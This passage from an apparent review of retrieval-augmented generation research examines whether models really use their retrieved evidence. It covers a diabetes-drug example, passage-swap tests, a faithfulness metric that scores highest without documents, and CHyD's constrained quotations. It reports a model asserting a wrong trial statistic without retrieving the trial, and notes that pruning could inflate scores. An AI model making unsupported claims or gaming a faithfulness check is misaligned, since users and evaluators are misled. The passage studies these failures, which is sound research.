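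One of the paper's examples concerns a man with diabetes and an earlier heart attack. The model rewarded only for correct answers recommended the right two drugs, but it claimed, without retrieving the trial, that one of them had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The fully trained model searched for the trial and correctly reported the 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

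Citation checks show whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether it influenced the answer. To test for influence, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages for other questions. The fully trained model then scored 58.5% and the model rewarded only for correct answers scored 69.4%, though the two are about equally accurate with the right passages. The fully trained model therefore clearly depended more on what it retrieved. The exact drops they report, 16.6 and 5.2 points, are less certain because the scores with the right passages match the averages over four complete benchmarks, while the scores with the wrong passages come from 800 questions.

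Even the fully trained model answered 54.6% of the questions correctly when every search returned nothing. Most of the questions are multiple choice, so some of these correct answers are guesses, but many probably come from memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce that evidence supports the claims, but not that the answer causally depends on that evidence.

Other search agents have similar problems. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the text it had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, the judge found that it did in 56% of cases. Search-R1 was rewarded only for correct answers. EviOmni was also rewarded mainly for correct answers, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it uses its evidence properly. HiLight's highlighter was trained in a similar way, but its generator stays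 fixed, so the training can't have taught the generator to ignore its documents.

### A faithfulness score that is highest without documents

A faithfulness metric can also mislead. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. It measured faithfulness with DeepEval, a software package that uses a language model as judge.

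| Input to the generator | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages (range over five methods) | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Answers written without any documents got the highest faithfulness score. Bal and Puhan explain that the metric checks for claims that contradict the passages, and these answers had no passages to contradict. They recommend reading the score together with relevance, which was very low for these answers.

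The metric can reward missing evidence, as the bridge example shows. If the only document is "The toll ended in 1950", the answer "The bridge opened in 1933" gets full marks because it contradicts nothing, even though the document doesn't support it. Adding "The bridge opened in 1932" to the evidence creates a contradiction and lowers the answer's score. A pruner such as Provence, which deletes sentences, could therefore raise this kind of score just by leaving the generator with less text to contradict. A fair comparison would count unsupported claims as errors and check every answer against the original documents.

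### Forcing quotations to match the source

Some systems ask the generator to put quotations from the documents in brackets, but it can still invent the words inside them. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CHyD that prevents this. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. After that, it can choose only a token that continues an exact run of text in one of the documents, or a closing bracket. CHyD sets the raw scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

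For example, after "[The bridge opened in", the four bridge sentences allow only "1932" or a closing bracket. RBG's copy distribution does not restrict the next word in this way.

Signé and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, one of them both with and without distracting passages. Between 98.1% and 100% of CHyD's quotations matched the source exactly. With ordinary bracketed quotations, the share was as low as 37.1%, for Mistral Nemo on a set of medical questions. CHyD's few failures seem to occur when the model produces the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, which doesn't trigger the constraint. The method is slower on long documents, taking 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per medical question instead of 1.6 to 2.5.

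The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets, so the model can still write an unsupported statement outside them. "The bridge opened in [1923]" passes because "1923" appears in the document. "The [bridge opened in 1932]" also passes when the source reads "Contrary to legend, no bridge opened in 1932". Signé and colleagues also distinguish copying a passage exactly from choosing the right one.

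An exact quotation doesn't prove that the answer depends on it either. A model may get "1932" from memory and then find a sentence in a document to quote the year from. Removing that sentence stops CHyD from quoting the year from it, but the model can still write "1932" without brackets.

### The missing test for sentence-scoring readers

There seems to be no published removal test for RBG, SelfElicit or HiLight. The closest work is *SELD* (2026), which studies how to detect evidence that compression has removed. It takes text pruned by Provence and deletes one of the remaining sentences that annotators marked as support. As a control, it instead deletes a remaining sentence that isn't support, keeping both prompts the same length. These pairs can show whether a generator responds to the loss of evidence after pruning. Showing that pruning made the generator depend more on the evidence would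 also require the same deletions in the unpruned text.

For SelfElicit and HiLight, the equivalent test would remove a supporting sentence from both the tagged and the untagged text, with a control sentence of the same length. If tags make answers depend more on evidence, removing the supporting sentence should cause more abstentions or changed answers with tags than without them. HotpotQA's annotations already identify the sentences to remove.

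The test should also run the reader again after each removal, because the reader could make the generator less likely to abstain. None of the three readers can indicate that the evidence is missing. If "The bridge opened in 1932" is removed, each could emphasise "Engineers designed the bridge in 1923" instead. The generator might then answer "1923" when it would otherwise have abstained.
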